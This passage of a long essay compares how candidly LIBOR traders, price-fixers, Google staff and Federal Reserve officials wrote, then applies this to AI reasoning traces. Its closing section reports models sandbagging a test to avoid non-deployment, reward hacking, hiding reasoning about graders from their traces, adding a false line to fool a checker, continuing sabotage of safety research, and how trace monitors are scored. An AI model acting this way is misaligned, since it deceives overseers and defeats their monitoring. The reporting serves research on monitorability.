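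This evidence is limited because the CFTC gives no count of requests before and after the move, and nobody could have counted the spoken ones. The Swiss franc trader was also already sending chats in January 2009, some months before the desks moved. He may have had more to ask for, too, since the bank's revenue from Swiss franc interest rate derivatives rose from over $15 million in 2007 to over $78 million in 2009. Still, RBS moved the desks for ordinary business reasons, and there is no sign that the traders' moral views or sense of humour changed that spring. If they wrote only because the practice felt normal or legitimate, they should have written about as much when they sat together.

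A chat message could wait until the submitter came back, and it left the figures on his screen while he filled in the day's rates. Distance doesn't explain why the traders used recorded systems, because they could also have reached him by mobile phone.

### Why hints were not enough

Traders could have disguised their requests, but a colleague who misunderstood a hint might have moved the rate the wrong way. The CFTC published an example from Barclays involving ISDAFIX, a benchmark for interest rate swaps. A trader told a broker that he wanted the ten-year rate higher and the two-year rate lower, and said how large the orders could be. Closer to 11 a.m., when it mattered, the broker checked that the trader would prefer not to "burn the two hundred or any part of it", meaning $200 million. The trader agreed. He wanted the order to move the benchmark without being filled. If he had made the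 order sound innocent, the broker might have filled it.

Exact figures also let a submitter show how large a favour he was doing. According to the FSA's 2012 notice on Barclays, a dollar trader at the bank asked a submitter in March 2006 what he planned to submit for the three-month rate. "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting," the submitter replied. The trader promised to write the submitter's name in golden letters in a book about the business, and the submitter said he would prefer this not to be in any book. He seems to have known how his email would look to outsiders, but he gave a figure because the trader wanted one.

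Some of the writing was meant only for the writer. On at least four occasions in 2006, a Barclays trader set calendar entries such as "Ask for Low Reset Rate" to remind himself to make a request, not to joke with anyone or impress them. Using writing as a memory aid in this way is a little like AI models writing in order to reason.

### Keeping track of favours

Traders at different banks had to rely on each other's promises because they could not enforce an agreement to rig a rate in court. The UBS trader who promised in February 2007 to "return the favour" was careful about the terms. He asked his friend at RBS for a low one-month rate, provided it did not hurt the friend's own position, and offered a high six-month rate "or whatever" in exchange.

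The next day he thanked his friend, asked for another low rate and offered help with the three-month and six-month rates. The friend said his own trading book was still tiny, but a low rate suited him too. They agreed which rates they wanted high and low for that day and the following Monday, and the UBS trader said he would talk to a third bank. Within a week the RBS trader was asking how many people his friend could get to submit a low one-month rate. By spelling out each favour, they made it harder to forget or deny, though nothing shows that either man went back to check old messages.

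Barclays traders went further and sometimes gave their friends proof. When they passed on a request from a trader at another bank, they blind-copied him on the email to the submitter. This makes sense if they worried more about losing a friend's trust than about leaving evidence. Noel Cryan, the broker who said that he had only pretended to pass on Tom Hayes's requests, could hardly have done so with a client who expected a copy.

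Traders also had to repay favours. In October 2006 a trader outside Barclays wrote that he was "a dead man" if the three-month dollar rate came in unchanged. Barclays submitted a figure half a basis point lower than the day before, and the trader promised his contact there a bottle of Bollinger.

In September 2008 a broker asked an RBS trader to take a trade from UBS and give it straight back, so that UBS would have a reason to pay the broker commission. He first suggested 100 billion yen, then raised it to 150 billion and offered lunch for the whole desk. Later that day he asked for another 100 billion, which would let the UBS trader pay him about $31,000. The CFTC found that the commission was payment for helping the UBS trader manipulate yen LIBOR. Because it is unusual to ask for two trades that cancel out, the broker had to be explicit about the size and direction of both.

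The RBS trader made a similar pair of trades with UBS in June 2009, after the recorded call in which a broker listed the banks he had already spoken to. The trades earned the same brokerage about $20,000, so the list was in effect a record of the work the broker was being paid for.

Submitters inside a bank could not expect commission, so traders often complimented them instead. Messages such as "u r a nice man" may have helped a trader get his next favour. RBS's main submitter granted only some of the requests that came from UBS, and the CFTC notes that he got on less well with the trader who passed them on than with other traders at RBS. When someone else asked him in September 2009 to lower two rates, he agreed "only as its you".

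### The Barclays submitter who objected

Some of the most damaging emails at Barclays came from its senior dollar LIBOR submitter, who disagreed with what the bank was doing. In late August 2007, as lending between banks dried up, he began sending colleagues regular emails about the market. He wrote that other banks' submissions were unrealistically low and often admitted that his own were too low as well.

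In an article on 3 September, Bloomberg asked what was happening at Barclays to make other banks charge it extra. Barclays' dollar submissions that day were the highest on the panel for at least three borrowing periods. The bank thought the press had wrongly concluded that it was short of cash. According to the CFTC's full order against Barclays (2012), senior treasury managers told the submitters not to stick the bank's "head above the parapet", which in practice meant staying within ten basis points of the other banks.

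On 29 November the submitters thought the right one-month rate was 5.50 per cent. Their supervisor warned on a conference call that this would put Barclays 20 basis points above the pack and "cause a shit storm". The group settled on 5.30, to match another bank.

Five days later the senior submitter emailed his supervisor that he had submitted 5.30 again. Barclays was offering to pay 5.40 for one-month money, and he would have submitted about 5.45 if he had been free to choose. He wrote that Barclays and the other banks were seen to be contributing "patently false rates" and were therefore "being dishonest by definition". He asked to discuss it urgently.

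The supervisor passed this on to senior management and to Compliance, the department responsible for making sure staff followed the rules. Two days later Compliance told the FSA that it was concerned about other banks' rates but that Barclays' own were within a reasonable range. Compliance did not speak to the submitter, and managers kept telling him to submit low rates.

Barclays staff were sometimes just as frank with officials. On 11 April 2008, one employee told Fabiola Ravazzolo, an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, "We know that we're not posting um, an honest Libor." According to CNNMoney's *Barclays admitted false Libor reports to Fed in '08* (2012), he explained that the bank wanted to avoid looking weak. The New York Fed's *Unofficial Transcript* begins with the two chatting about how quiet the week had been. Six days later, a manager told the FSA that Barclays was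 "not clean clean, but clean in principle".

These speakers knew they were talking to officials, so they had not misjudged their audience. But Barclays was not consistently open. In March 2008 a submitter intended to tell the FSA that the bank was paying 20 basis points above LIBOR for one-year money. After he spoke to a manager, Barclays told the FSA it was paying no more than LIBOR. In May the bank told the press it always quoted accurate and fair rates.

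That October, after a conversation between the Bank of England and a senior person at Barclays, managers told the submitters to cut their rates further. The submitters believed the order came from the Bank of England, but the FSA concluded that this was a misunderstanding. The senior dollar submitter wrote to his supervisor that he would "reluctantly, gradually and artificially" bring his rates into line and would not post honest prices. The CFTC (2012) quoted this email when it announced a $200 million penalty against Barclays.

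In another email, sent on 29 October and copied to Compliance, a submitter warned that following the instruction meant "breaking the BBA rules" (British Bankers' Association). The submitter said the breaches would continue until senior management withdrew the instruction or the rules changed. Compliance replied that Barclays should submit the rates it actually saw, but a senior manager repeated the instruction three days later.

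The email of December 2007 reads like a protest, because the submitter was trying to get his managers to change what they were doing. The emails of October 2008 look more like self-protection. Their writers agreed to follow instructions but recorded their objections and whose idea it was. Either purpose required blunt language. A vague complaint would have been easy to ignore and useless later as proof that the writer had objected.

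Lowballing needed few instructions, but at Barclays it produced more than 18 months of incriminating emails and recorded calls. Much of this material exists because the submitters kept objecting or asking what to do. The FSA's notice quotes no similar protest from a submitter about traders' requests, possibly because a submitter could refuse a friend, whereas lowballing was an order he might later be blamed for following.

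### Price-fixers who knew the law

People who expect prosecution have a strong reason to keep their scheme out of writing, but they still need to coordinate. Geis describes in *White Collar Crime* how several vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse, the two largest American makers of heavy electrical equipment, stood in a federal courtroom in Philadelphia on 6 February 1961. They were defendants in the price-fixing case, and participants in the conspiracy had called their meetings "choir practice". The conspiracy involved 40 manufacturers and more than 20 product lines, according to Open Science ASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”*.

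A conspiracy's need for secrecy conflicts with its need for efficiency. Suppose ten people want to fix prices. If one person coordinates everything, the group needs only nine links, and news can get from anyone to anyone else in at most two steps. But the coordinator can identify all nine others to a prosecutor. If the ten form a chain, they also need nine links, and each person can identify at most two others, but a message may take nine steps to arrive and can get garbled on the way.

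The sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied this problem in their 1993 paper *The Social Organization of Conspiracy*. They used archival records to reconstruct who communicated with whom in the conspiracies over switchgear, transformers and turbines. Earlier experiments with small groups had suggested that a central coordinator works best for simple tasks and a more spread-out network for complicated ones.

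Baker and Faulkner found the opposite. The switchgear and transformer conspiracies, which needed relatively little information, had decentralized networks, while the turbine conspiracy, which needed more, had a centralized one. They concluded that the need for concealment had shaped the networks more than efficiency had, although the amount of information participants had to exchange also mattered. People with more direct contacts were also more likely to be convicted, presumably because each contact was a potential witness who could testify from memory even if nothing had been written down.

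Ponce and Roldán (2017), in *How a cartel operates*, found that a later cartel of graphite electrode makers had a decentralized network. Relatively few of the possible pairs of participants were in contact, and they suggest this may have been deliberate, to protect the cartel. But their data came from the European Commission, so some pairs who seem unconnected may have had contact that the Commission never discovered.

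The yen LIBOR traders were much less careful about who knew what, and traders heard about requests to move the rate through gossip. In August 2007, an RBS trader who had been out with a broker reported that the UBS yen trader asked the broker's yen desk every day to tell all the banks to submit low rates.

The traders could be secretive when it affected their profits. In February 2007 a Barclays trader planned to push down three-month Euribor on 19 March, when many futures contracts would settle. He told a trader at another bank in an instant message, but warned him to "keep it to yourself otherwise it won't work". After the rate came out, he explained that "the trick is you must not do this alone". He needed other banks' help to move the rate, but every person he told could spoil the trade. The price-fixers had the same problem with prosecutors, because anyone they worked with could report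 them, but the trader didn't mention prosecutors.

### The schemes nobody wrote down

A scheme that leaves no written trace is harder to discover and harder to prove. The known cases therefore exaggerate how candid wrongdoers are, which is an example of a selection effect. Suppose that there are 100 schemes, half of them candid and half discreet, and that investigators uncover 40 per cent of the candid ones but only 10 per cent of the discreet ones. These numbers are invented, but the effect is easy to see:

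| | Candid schemes | Discreet schemes |
|---|---|---|
| All schemes | 50 | 50 |
| Discovered | 20 | 5 |

Investigators find candid records in four-fifths of the schemes they discover, although only half of all schemes have them. If only 20 of the 100 schemes had them, investigators would discover eight of those and eight of the other 80, so candour would still seem as common as discretion.

The same thing happens within a single case. The Swiss franc trader at RBS had been asking for favours aloud since at least late 2006, so anyone who counted only his messages might mistakenly conclude that he began asking much more often in 2009. Enron's emails are similarly biased because its two most senior executives wrote few of them.

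The effect may be smaller for LIBOR than the example suggests. Journalists questioned the submitted rates in 2007 and 2008, before any of the traders' chats became public, so suspicion did not depend on candid messages. The messages probably mattered more later, when investigators had to work out what they could prove about particular traders and days. The electrical equipment case also shows that prosecutors can catch discreet conspirators if enough of them talk. We can't estimate what proportion of schemes left candid records, because nobody has a list of the schemes that went undetected.

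Groups that came to see their conduct as ordinary but arranged it aloud are largely missing from the evidence, which weakens normalization as a general account of wrongdoing. This gap has little effect on the argument from the RBS desks, which compares the same people at different times within one discovered case. It also doesn't show whether a given trader was joking or believed the practice was legitimate.

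Selection bias in the published records most weakens the view that people misjudge who will read their messages. Every incriminating chat that a regulator has published comes from someone who either expected no regulator to read it or took the risk and was caught. People who correctly foresaw an investigation and kept quiet left no chats to publish. The published records would therefore make wrongdoers look careless even if most of them judged the risk well.

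## What people did once they knew someone was reading

Traders' behaviour after they heard about an investigation is the easiest way to judge how much they cared who was reading. In 2010, LIBOR traders began to learn that regulators were investigating the benchmark. They could stop asking for favourable rates, keep asking but not in writing, or carry on as before. The five explanations predict different choices.

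| Why people wrote candidly | What should happen when scrutiny arrives | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The practice had become routine | Nothing changes at first, because the group still sees nothing unusual in it | People quickly start hiding it |
| They believed it was legitimate | Nothing changes until someone tells them the rules forbid it, and then the conduct stops | They carry on in secret |
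| The talk was banter | Only the talk stops, and the rates stay the same because the talk never affected them | They repeat the request in private |
| They misjudged who would read it | Only the writing stops | They know who is reading and keep writing |
| The writing did a job | The conduct continues and the messages move to another channel that works as well; people without one keep writing or give up | They stop writing and manage just as well without any substitute |

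A trader who replaces a chat with a phone call may be avoiding someone who reads his chats, or he may find that the phone works just as well. To separate those two explanations, we need cases where a phone call or a walk across the trading floor would not work.

### RBS in the autumn of 2010

Before RBS was under investigation, a broker was already cautious enough to hide who wanted a favour from the bank, though he didn't hide the request itself. On 3 March 2010 he asked the bank's yen submitter whether three-month LIBOR might fall, saying "a mutual friend" would love it to. When the submitter guessed the friend's name, the broker replied "shhh", and then offered him a steak in return for a small drop.

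That April the CFTC asked RBS to investigate its own dollar LIBOR submissions. The request had no visible effect on the yen desk at first, perhaps because the traders hadn't heard about it. On 20 May the senior yen trader, who had moved from Tokyo to Singapore, asked two colleagues by chat to get the six-month yen rate raised by a basis point, and both agreed.

By the summer the yen traders knew about the investigation. On 24 September the senior trader asked for the six-month rate to go up by two basis points. His colleague in London said he would mention it to the submitter, but added "no emails anymore", apparently because of the yen trader who had asked RBS for favours when he worked at UBS. The two then joked that this man had phoned the British Bankers' Association to demand a change in how it set LIBOR.

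On 22 November the senior trader wanted a lower three-month rate and a higher six-month one. His colleague warned him that "the FED are all over us about libors". The senior trader asked whether that was about the dollar, and said he didn't think anyone cared about yen LIBOR. His colleague answered, "Not yet," and said he would walk over to make the request.

Two days later the senior trader himself wrote to the submitter, asking for one more basis point on the six-month rate and saying it would help his position "tremendously". The submitter replied that he was happy with current levels, and the senior trader told him it was no problem. The submitter then phoned him, and the CFTC had a recording of this call too. The submitter explained that "we're not allowed to have those conversations" on instant messages, and both men laughed. "Leave it with me," the submitter said, "and uh, it won't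 be a problem."

An investigator who had only the chat would have seen a submitter politely turn down an improper request. Some of the written refusals in other archives could be just as insincere. Anyone who penalizes candid writing, including a developer training an AI model, risks getting more such refusals.

It is hard to see why the submitter would write a false refusal if he believed the practice was legitimate. If he had thought one more basis point was within an honest range, he could have written that. If he feared that an investigator would misunderstand a harmless message, he had a reason to write nothing, but not to write something untrue. He also can't have taken the request as a joke, since he phoned specifically to grant it.

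The senior trader, by contrast, put all three of that autumn's requests in writing. When the submitter told him about the rule, he said, "Oh, sorry about that. I didn't know." He was apologizing for putting the requests in writing. In the part of the call that the CFTC quotes, neither man brought up whether the request itself was acceptable, which is roughly what normalization would predict. Location probably mattered too, because the colleague in London could walk to the submitter's desk, while the senior trader was in Singapore.

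It seems odd that the submitter felt safer on a recorded line. He may have forgotten about the recording, or reasoned that calls are harder to search. Anyone can search years of chats for the word "libor" in seconds, but somebody has to listen to a tape, as the utility that transcribed Enron's calls had to do.

The investigation therefore led some people at RBS to change what they wrote before they changed their conduct. Traders there engaged in similar misconduct involving two Singapore benchmarks until August 2011, while the bank was investigating itself.

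### Hayes and the brokers

Tom Hayes had also become careful by 2010, when he was at Citigroup. That March he asked a junior colleague in Tokyo to help him push a rate lower. He told the colleague to have "a quiet word" with the person who set the rate and to "make sure not to put it in writing", the journalist Liam Vaughan reported from the brokers' trial. Hayes sent this in an instant message, which prosecutors read to the jury five years later.

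The message is some evidence against Hayes's claim that he thought his requests were legitimate, but it isn't conclusive. When the Supreme Court quashed his conviction, it left open whether he believed this. Hayes had recently joined a new bank and may have expected people there to disapprove of a practice he considered acceptable, or he may have worried that outsiders would misread it. He may also have changed his mind since his years at UBS, when he sent most of his requests.

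In the same week Hayes pressed two brokers, Darrell Read and Terry Farr, to lean on their contacts at the banks. By then some of the people who set rates were resisting. In May Farr warned Hayes that they had gone "right f---ing funny on it lately". On 5 July Farr emailed that one of his banks had texted to ask him not to mention LIBOR again, and that he couldn't help.

If the submitter refused even to discuss LIBOR with a broker, the conduct itself may have stopped, and not just the writing, at least between Farr and that bank. But we know about the text only from Farr's email, and a broker could easily have used such an excuse to put off a demanding client. Read told the jury that he had invented excuses for Hayes, though Farr said that his own efforts were real. The jury acquitted both men.

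### Currency chats and private phones

Currency traders had plenty of warning that investigators read chats. Yet in December 2011, 20 months after the CFTC's request to RBS, traders at three banks wrote to each other about whether a newcomer would add value to their "cartell". By the end of 2012, Barclays and UBS had settled with regulators over LIBOR, and the regulators had published pages of embarrassing messages. In the New York case that ended in acquittals, prosecutors alleged that traders had coordinated until 2013.

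The traders may have thought the LIBOR investigation was only about LIBOR, much as the senior trader at RBS thought an inquiry into the dollar had nothing to do with the yen. They also had a practical reason to keep writing. A trader at Citigroup could not walk over to a desk at JPMorgan, and several people sometimes had to compare orders in the minutes before a fix, which is much easier in a group chat than in a series of phone calls. This is the best evidence from trading that people keep writing when nothing else works, although it would be stronger if we knew the traders had thought about the risk.

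Late in 2013, as regulators turned to the currency market, several large banks banned chat rooms shared with traders at other firms. The bans should have reduced coordination if traders needed the chat rooms for it, and only moved the talk elsewhere if they didn't. It is difficult to tell which happened, because the banks have no copies of conversations on traders' own phones.

Bank staff did use their own phones. In December 2021 JPMorgan paid $200 million for failing to monitor employees' use of WhatsApp and iMessage. According to Finance Magnates, 16 Wall Street firms paid a total of $1.1 billion in 2022 for similar failures. ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled with 77 firms from 2021 through 2024. Compliance Week put the combined penalties from the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission at nearly $3.6 billion.

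These cases are weaker evidence of misconduct than the size of the fines suggests. Intelligize's *Regulators Continue Costly Crackdown on Off-Channel Communications* notes that regulators did not allege bad intent by the employees. The firms had broken a rule that required them to keep business messages, and a banker might use WhatsApp because his client does. Still, Compliance Week's *Latest off-channel comms sweep nets SEC, CFTC $477M in fines* reports that violations were pervasive, even among the senior managers who were supposed to enforce the policy, so ignoring the rule had apparently become routine.

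The campaign has since faded. In January 2025 the SEC settled with another group of firms on much easier terms, and it later refused to revise the earlier settlements to match, according to Cook and Ruppert of FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results* describes private-messaging cases as "notably absent" from that year's results, although the fiscal year included the January settlements. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the agency had moved away from pursuing volume and "record-setting penalties", as quoted in Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul*. In March 2026 the SEC was ordered to produce information it had withheld about how it imposed these penalties, according to Morgan Lewis' *Securities Enforcement Roundup* (2026).

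### Google's careful writers

Google began preparing its staff for hostile readers years before the US government sued it. In a September 2008 memo, its general counsel, Kent Walker, asked employees to "think twice before you write about hot topics" and announced that Google would stop keeping certain internal chats by default. From then on, Google deleted those chats after 24 hours unless an employee switched the history on. In *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, Edelman, a longtime critic of the company who has collected the relevant court filings, quotes training material that called an off-the-record chat better than an email because Google did not keep the chat.

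Google also taught employees which words to avoid. A 2011 presentation for the search team warned against "market share" and "dominance", and against metaphors from war or sport. By 2019 the company was telling employees to assume that regulators would see every document they produced. It trained them to copy in a lawyer when they wrote about certain contracts. Its outside lawyers later withheld tens of thousands of documents as legally privileged, but had to hand them over after a second review.

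In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search. He was "taken aback" by how far the company had gone to avoid a paper trail. He thought Google had trained its employees "rather effectively" not to create damaging evidence, because the case lacked the blunt messages that had helped prove earlier monopoly cases. He did not sanction Google for deleting chats, since sanctions would not have changed his conclusions, but he said he did not condone the deletions.

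Two other judges criticized Google. In the case over its app store, Judge James Donato found that the company had intentionally failed to preserve evidence, and held that jurors could be told they might infer that the missing chats were unfavourable to it. Judge Leonie Brinkema, who found that Google had illegally monopolized advertising technology, wrote that its handling of evidence "may well be sanctionable". She saw no need for sanctions because the government had won on the evidence it had, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*.

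It is unclear how much the courts missed. In one case, an expert for the plaintiffs calculated that 18,566 of 21,269 chat messages in a sample, or 87 per cent, were gone. Google disputes that it hid anything and argued that it had handed over "mountains" of electronic information (Sawicki, 2025, *Google Fights MDL Plaintiffs' Sanctions Bid Over Lost Chats*).

Some requests to avoid leaving a record were themselves recorded, as Hayes's advice to his colleague was. Edelman quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asking in a group chat whether they could turn its history off.

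None of this proves that Google's employees thought they were breaking the law. Lawyers give similar advice to innocent companies, because a court might take a salesman's boast about crushing a rival literally. Google discouraged candid remarks, but it still had to keep its exclusive agreements with phone makers and browser companies in writing, because it needed terms it could enforce. Mehta based his ruling on those agreements.

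### Federal Reserve meetings after 1993

A company or trader under investigation has several reasons to change their behavior, and we rarely know what they believed beforehand. The best evidence on the effect of knowing someone is reading, apart from those other reasons, comes from people nobody suspected of a crime.

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. The staff did record over them, but kept typed transcripts. Most members learned about the transcripts in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members could reasonably assume it would do the same with new ones.

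The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that month that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) tested his prediction in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, which the Quarterly Journal of Economics published in 2018. They compared the four years before the discovery with the four years after it, using the 19 members serving at the time. Transcripts exist for both periods, so they could see how members spoke when they thought no outsider would ever read their words, which traders' archives don't show.

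The researchers analysed two parts of each meeting separately. Members first presented their views of the economy, which they had prepared over several weeks. They then discussed what to do about interest rates and had to respond to Greenspan's proposal and to one another.

In the policy discussion, Fed committee members spoke about 30 per cent more words after 1993 but made 16 per cent fewer separate statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. They had begun to read out longer, more scripted speeches. But the Fed also began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions, and the economy had changed, which may also have affected the discussion.

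To deal with this, Hansen and colleagues used the fact that newcomers have more to prove. A member with decades at the Fed already has a reputation, so a new audience should matter less to him. Their model for each measure of speech was roughly:

speech = member's usual level + that meeting's level + *a* × experience + *b* × experience × (1 after October 1993, 0 before)

The level for each meeting absorbs anything that affected everyone, such as a recession or the editing of the transcripts. The number *b* shows whether experience began to make a different kind of difference once members knew about the transcripts. For example, *b* was −0.21 for the count of numbers that members mentioned when discussing the economy. Over 20 years of experience that comes to:

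20 × 0.21 = 4.2

So a newcomer's use of numbers rose by about four more per meeting than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. The average before 1993 was 8.32, so this is an increase of about half. The results for the policy discussion were:

| Policy discussion | Average change, all members | Extra change for a member with 20 years less experience |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | No clear difference |
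| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers mentioned | +45% | +78% |

Newcomers also kept to a narrower range of topics when discussing policy. Their estimated chance of not dissenting rose by 3.5 per cent relative to veterans, though this is one of the weaker findings. The researchers inferred dissent from the topics people raised. When they instead used an earlier hand-coded record of spoken disagreement, the effect was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

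There were gains too. Newcomers used more data when presenting their views of the economy and covered topics their colleagues had not. They also became more influential. The topics a newcomer raised in one policy discussion became 1 to 6 per cent better at predicting what others discussed at the next meeting, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. Their influence on Greenspan rose by 2 to 12 per cent. The researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation probably outweighed the loss from conformity, though they don't claim that interest rate decisions improved.

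To check whether newcomers had already been changing before 1993, the researchers repeated the analysis as though members had learned about the transcripts in October 1990. Nearly all the effects were statistically insignificant, as they should be if newcomers had not already been changing. However, the estimated extra increase in newcomers' use of numbers when discussing the economy was almost the same at the false date (47.5 per cent) as at the real one (48.1 per cent). The false-date estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from chance, but it makes that increase less convincing. The drop in newcomers' questions is more convincing, because the false-date estimate was half the size of the real one and also indistinguishable from chance.

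Some disagreement may have moved out of the meeting and into private negotiation, which is where Calomiris (2020) writes that members now settle embarrassing disagreements. The Fed's governors, who work in Washington alongside the chairman, cast 204 dissenting votes between 1957 and 1993 but only four in the next 20 years. Transcripts can't fully explain that drop, because the Fed was already publishing votes. A former governor said Greenspan would visit each governor privately in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues' results became stronger when they left out the governors, so these private conversations probably don't account for the changes they measured.

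Fed officials asked fewer questions once they knew the public would read their words, even though they had nothing illegal to hide and the public would not see them for five years. So if a trader becomes guarded when he hears about an investigation, that doesn't show that he thinks he is guilty. This does not excuse the RBS submitter, who granted in private a request he had just refused in writing.

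### Which explanations survive

For that submitter, the best explanation is that he had misjudged who would read his messages. Once he knew that investigators might see them, he changed the written record but kept granting favours. He can hardly have thought the practice was above suspicion in November 2010, but he may have thought so in 2007, because the investigation may have first made him doubt it.

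Routine better explains the senior yen trader's behavior. He kept making requests in writing for months after the desk knew about the inquiry, and he treated the ban on such messages as a minor rule he hadn't heard of. Normalization doesn't explain why his colleagues became secretive so quickly, but it helps explain why they continued the practice through a different medium. Hayes may have believed his requests were legitimate, although his advice to a junior colleague makes this less likely for 2010 than for his earlier years.

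The banter explanation remains plausible mainly for brokers. A broker who had only pretended to help could tell his client that the banks had gone quiet and lose only his commission. Banter doesn't explain well why some traders repeated a request in person or by phone.

The best explanation for the currency traders' candid records is that writing was useful to them and that they had a narrow idea of what interested regulators. It also explains the records Google kept.

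The rarest response in the records of these cases is that people stopped. The bank that texted Farr may be an example. There may have been many others, because a submitter who read about the investigation and quietly began to enter honest rates would have left no message to publish.

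## How candid AI reasoning traces are

Traders wrote their messages to other people, but much of what an AI model writes isn't addressed to anyone. Before it answers a hard question or takes an action, it usually writes out its working, which researchers call its reasoning trace or chain of thought. Developers keep these traces and use other models to search them for misbehaviour.

Some traces are as frank as anything in the RBS chats. In one test, OpenAI researchers told a model they would not deploy it if it showed advanced cybersecurity knowledge, then gave it a multiple-choice question. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) quotes these lines from the model's trace: "So choose C to be wrong. Do it."

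### Why models write out their working

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the text so far through a fixed stack of layers of computation, each passing its results to the next. It then adds the token to the text and runs the stack again.

The height of the stack limits how many steps the model can do in sequence before it has to write something. Suppose that a model has 100 layers, that each layer can do one step of a calculation, and that the calculation has 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. The model then needs at least:

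1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 runs

A model can only get a result from its last layer back to its first by writing it down as a token, so it has to write out intermediate results, much as a person does long multiplication on paper. Real layers do many things at once, so these numbers only illustrate the limit. But a model can't plan a long and complicated task without writing some of the plan down.

A model's reasoning traces depend on how it was trained. Developers first train the model on an enormous amount of human text, which is why its traces are mostly in ordinary language. They then use reinforcement learning, scoring the model's attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. If they score only the final result, training favours traces that help produce good results, whether or not the traces accurately explain those results.

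A trace can therefore leave out what drove the answer. The model does not have to write down anything it can compute in a single run of the stack, and a hint in the question might push it towards one answer without the trace mentioning the hint. The model may also settle on an answer early and then write a justification for it. The Record reports that research by the AI company Anthropic has found that traces are often inaccurate, though follow-up work by the evaluation group METR suggests that they can still be highly informative.

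### Testing what a reader can learn

Guan and colleagues measured monitorability, which is how well a reader of the trace can tell what the model is doing and why. The trace doesn't have to describe everything inside the model, as long as the reader can find what they are looking for. The reader in these tests was usually another model, GPT-5 Thinking.

In *intervention* tests, the researchers changed something in the question and checked whether the reader could tell that the change had affected the answer. They might add, for example, that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. The difficulty is that the model might have chosen D anyway. Suppose it would otherwise guess among four options, and that with the hint it follows the professor 80 per cent of the time and guesses the rest of the time. It then chooses D in:

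0.80 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 85% of cases

That is 60 percentage points more than the 25 per cent it would have reached by guessing. So the hint must have caused at least 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or about 71 per cent, of the D answers, and a reader who detects the hint's influence in that share of them gets the maximum detection score.

In *process* tests, the model was given mathematics and physics problems that experts believed could be solved in only a few ways. If the model got the right answer, it had almost certainly used one of these methods, and the reader had to find that method in the trace. One problem asked for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and the trace had to mention an idea such as time dilation.

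*Outcome-property* tests used situations in which the model's conduct showed what it had done. Some of the programming tasks were impossible, so a model that passed all the automatic checks must have cheated by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, which is called reward hacking. One model considered tampering with the program's clock and wrote that this was "arguably cheating". The test checks the model's words against separate evidence of what happened, much as the FSA compared Barclays traders' requests with the rates the bank submitted.

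The researchers scored the reader by multiplying the share of real cases it caught by the share of innocent cases it cleared. A reader that catches 90 per cent and clears 95 per cent scores 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

Readers did much better with the trace alone than with only the model's actions and final answer. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Most of the models were fairly monitorable, though none was perfect, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. OpenAI's models may have had an advantage, because every reader was also an OpenAI model.

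The researchers also tracked two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, during reinforcement learning. Their monitorability rose early in training and then stayed roughly level, apart from a dip for Codex Max. Training for good results had not so far made these models less candid.

A frank trace can still be hard to read. In 2025 OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published tests of whether models would secretly act against their instructions, and some of o3's traces contained odd grammar and words that seemed out of place. Guan and colleagues, who reused five of the tests, argue that monitorability scores would fall if such oddities hid anything important. For traces of similar length, o3 scored about as well as two of the three models from other companies, but this comparison excluded tests that required tools, including the Apollo tests.

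### What the models left unwritten

System cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, contain more worrying evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. Anthropic's researchers examined the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. In a small number of training episodes, they found signs that the model was working out how a grader would score it, although the trace contained no mention of a grader. In one case it was working out how to keep the grader from noticing some of its actions.

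The Substack writer akulakov describes another example from the card. The model used macros, a kind of small program, in a task that forbade them. It then added a line to its script stating that it had used none, which had no effect except perhaps to fool an automatic checker. A tool translated the model's activations into words, and its output referred to a trick for hiding intent from such checks. Nothing about the trick appeared in the trace. The translation could be wrong, though the useless line supports it.

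Such unwritten reasoning also extended beyond graders. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests.

Another test started Mythos Preview partway through a task in which it had apparently already begun to undermine safety research. An early version continued the sabotage in 12 per cent of cases and a later one in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the older Claude Opus 4.6. When Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning trace did not match its actions in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for Opus 4.6. This is a little like the RBS submitter who refused a request in a chat and granted it by phone, except that the model's refusal or silence was in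 its own reasoning.

The card also describes some very candid traces. In one, the model had got the exact answer to an estimation question by a forbidden method, and wrote that it should make sure its final answer was not too accurate. To check whether the traces contained a hidden code, Anthropic trained one copy of the model on ordinary traces and another on paraphrased ones, since paraphrasing would destroy most codes. The copies did about equally well at mathematics, so the useful content of those traces was probably in their plain meaning. This evidence suggests that the traces leave things out more than they hide them in code. Anthropic had also mistakenly exposed some of the model's traces to scoring during training, which may have made them less candid.

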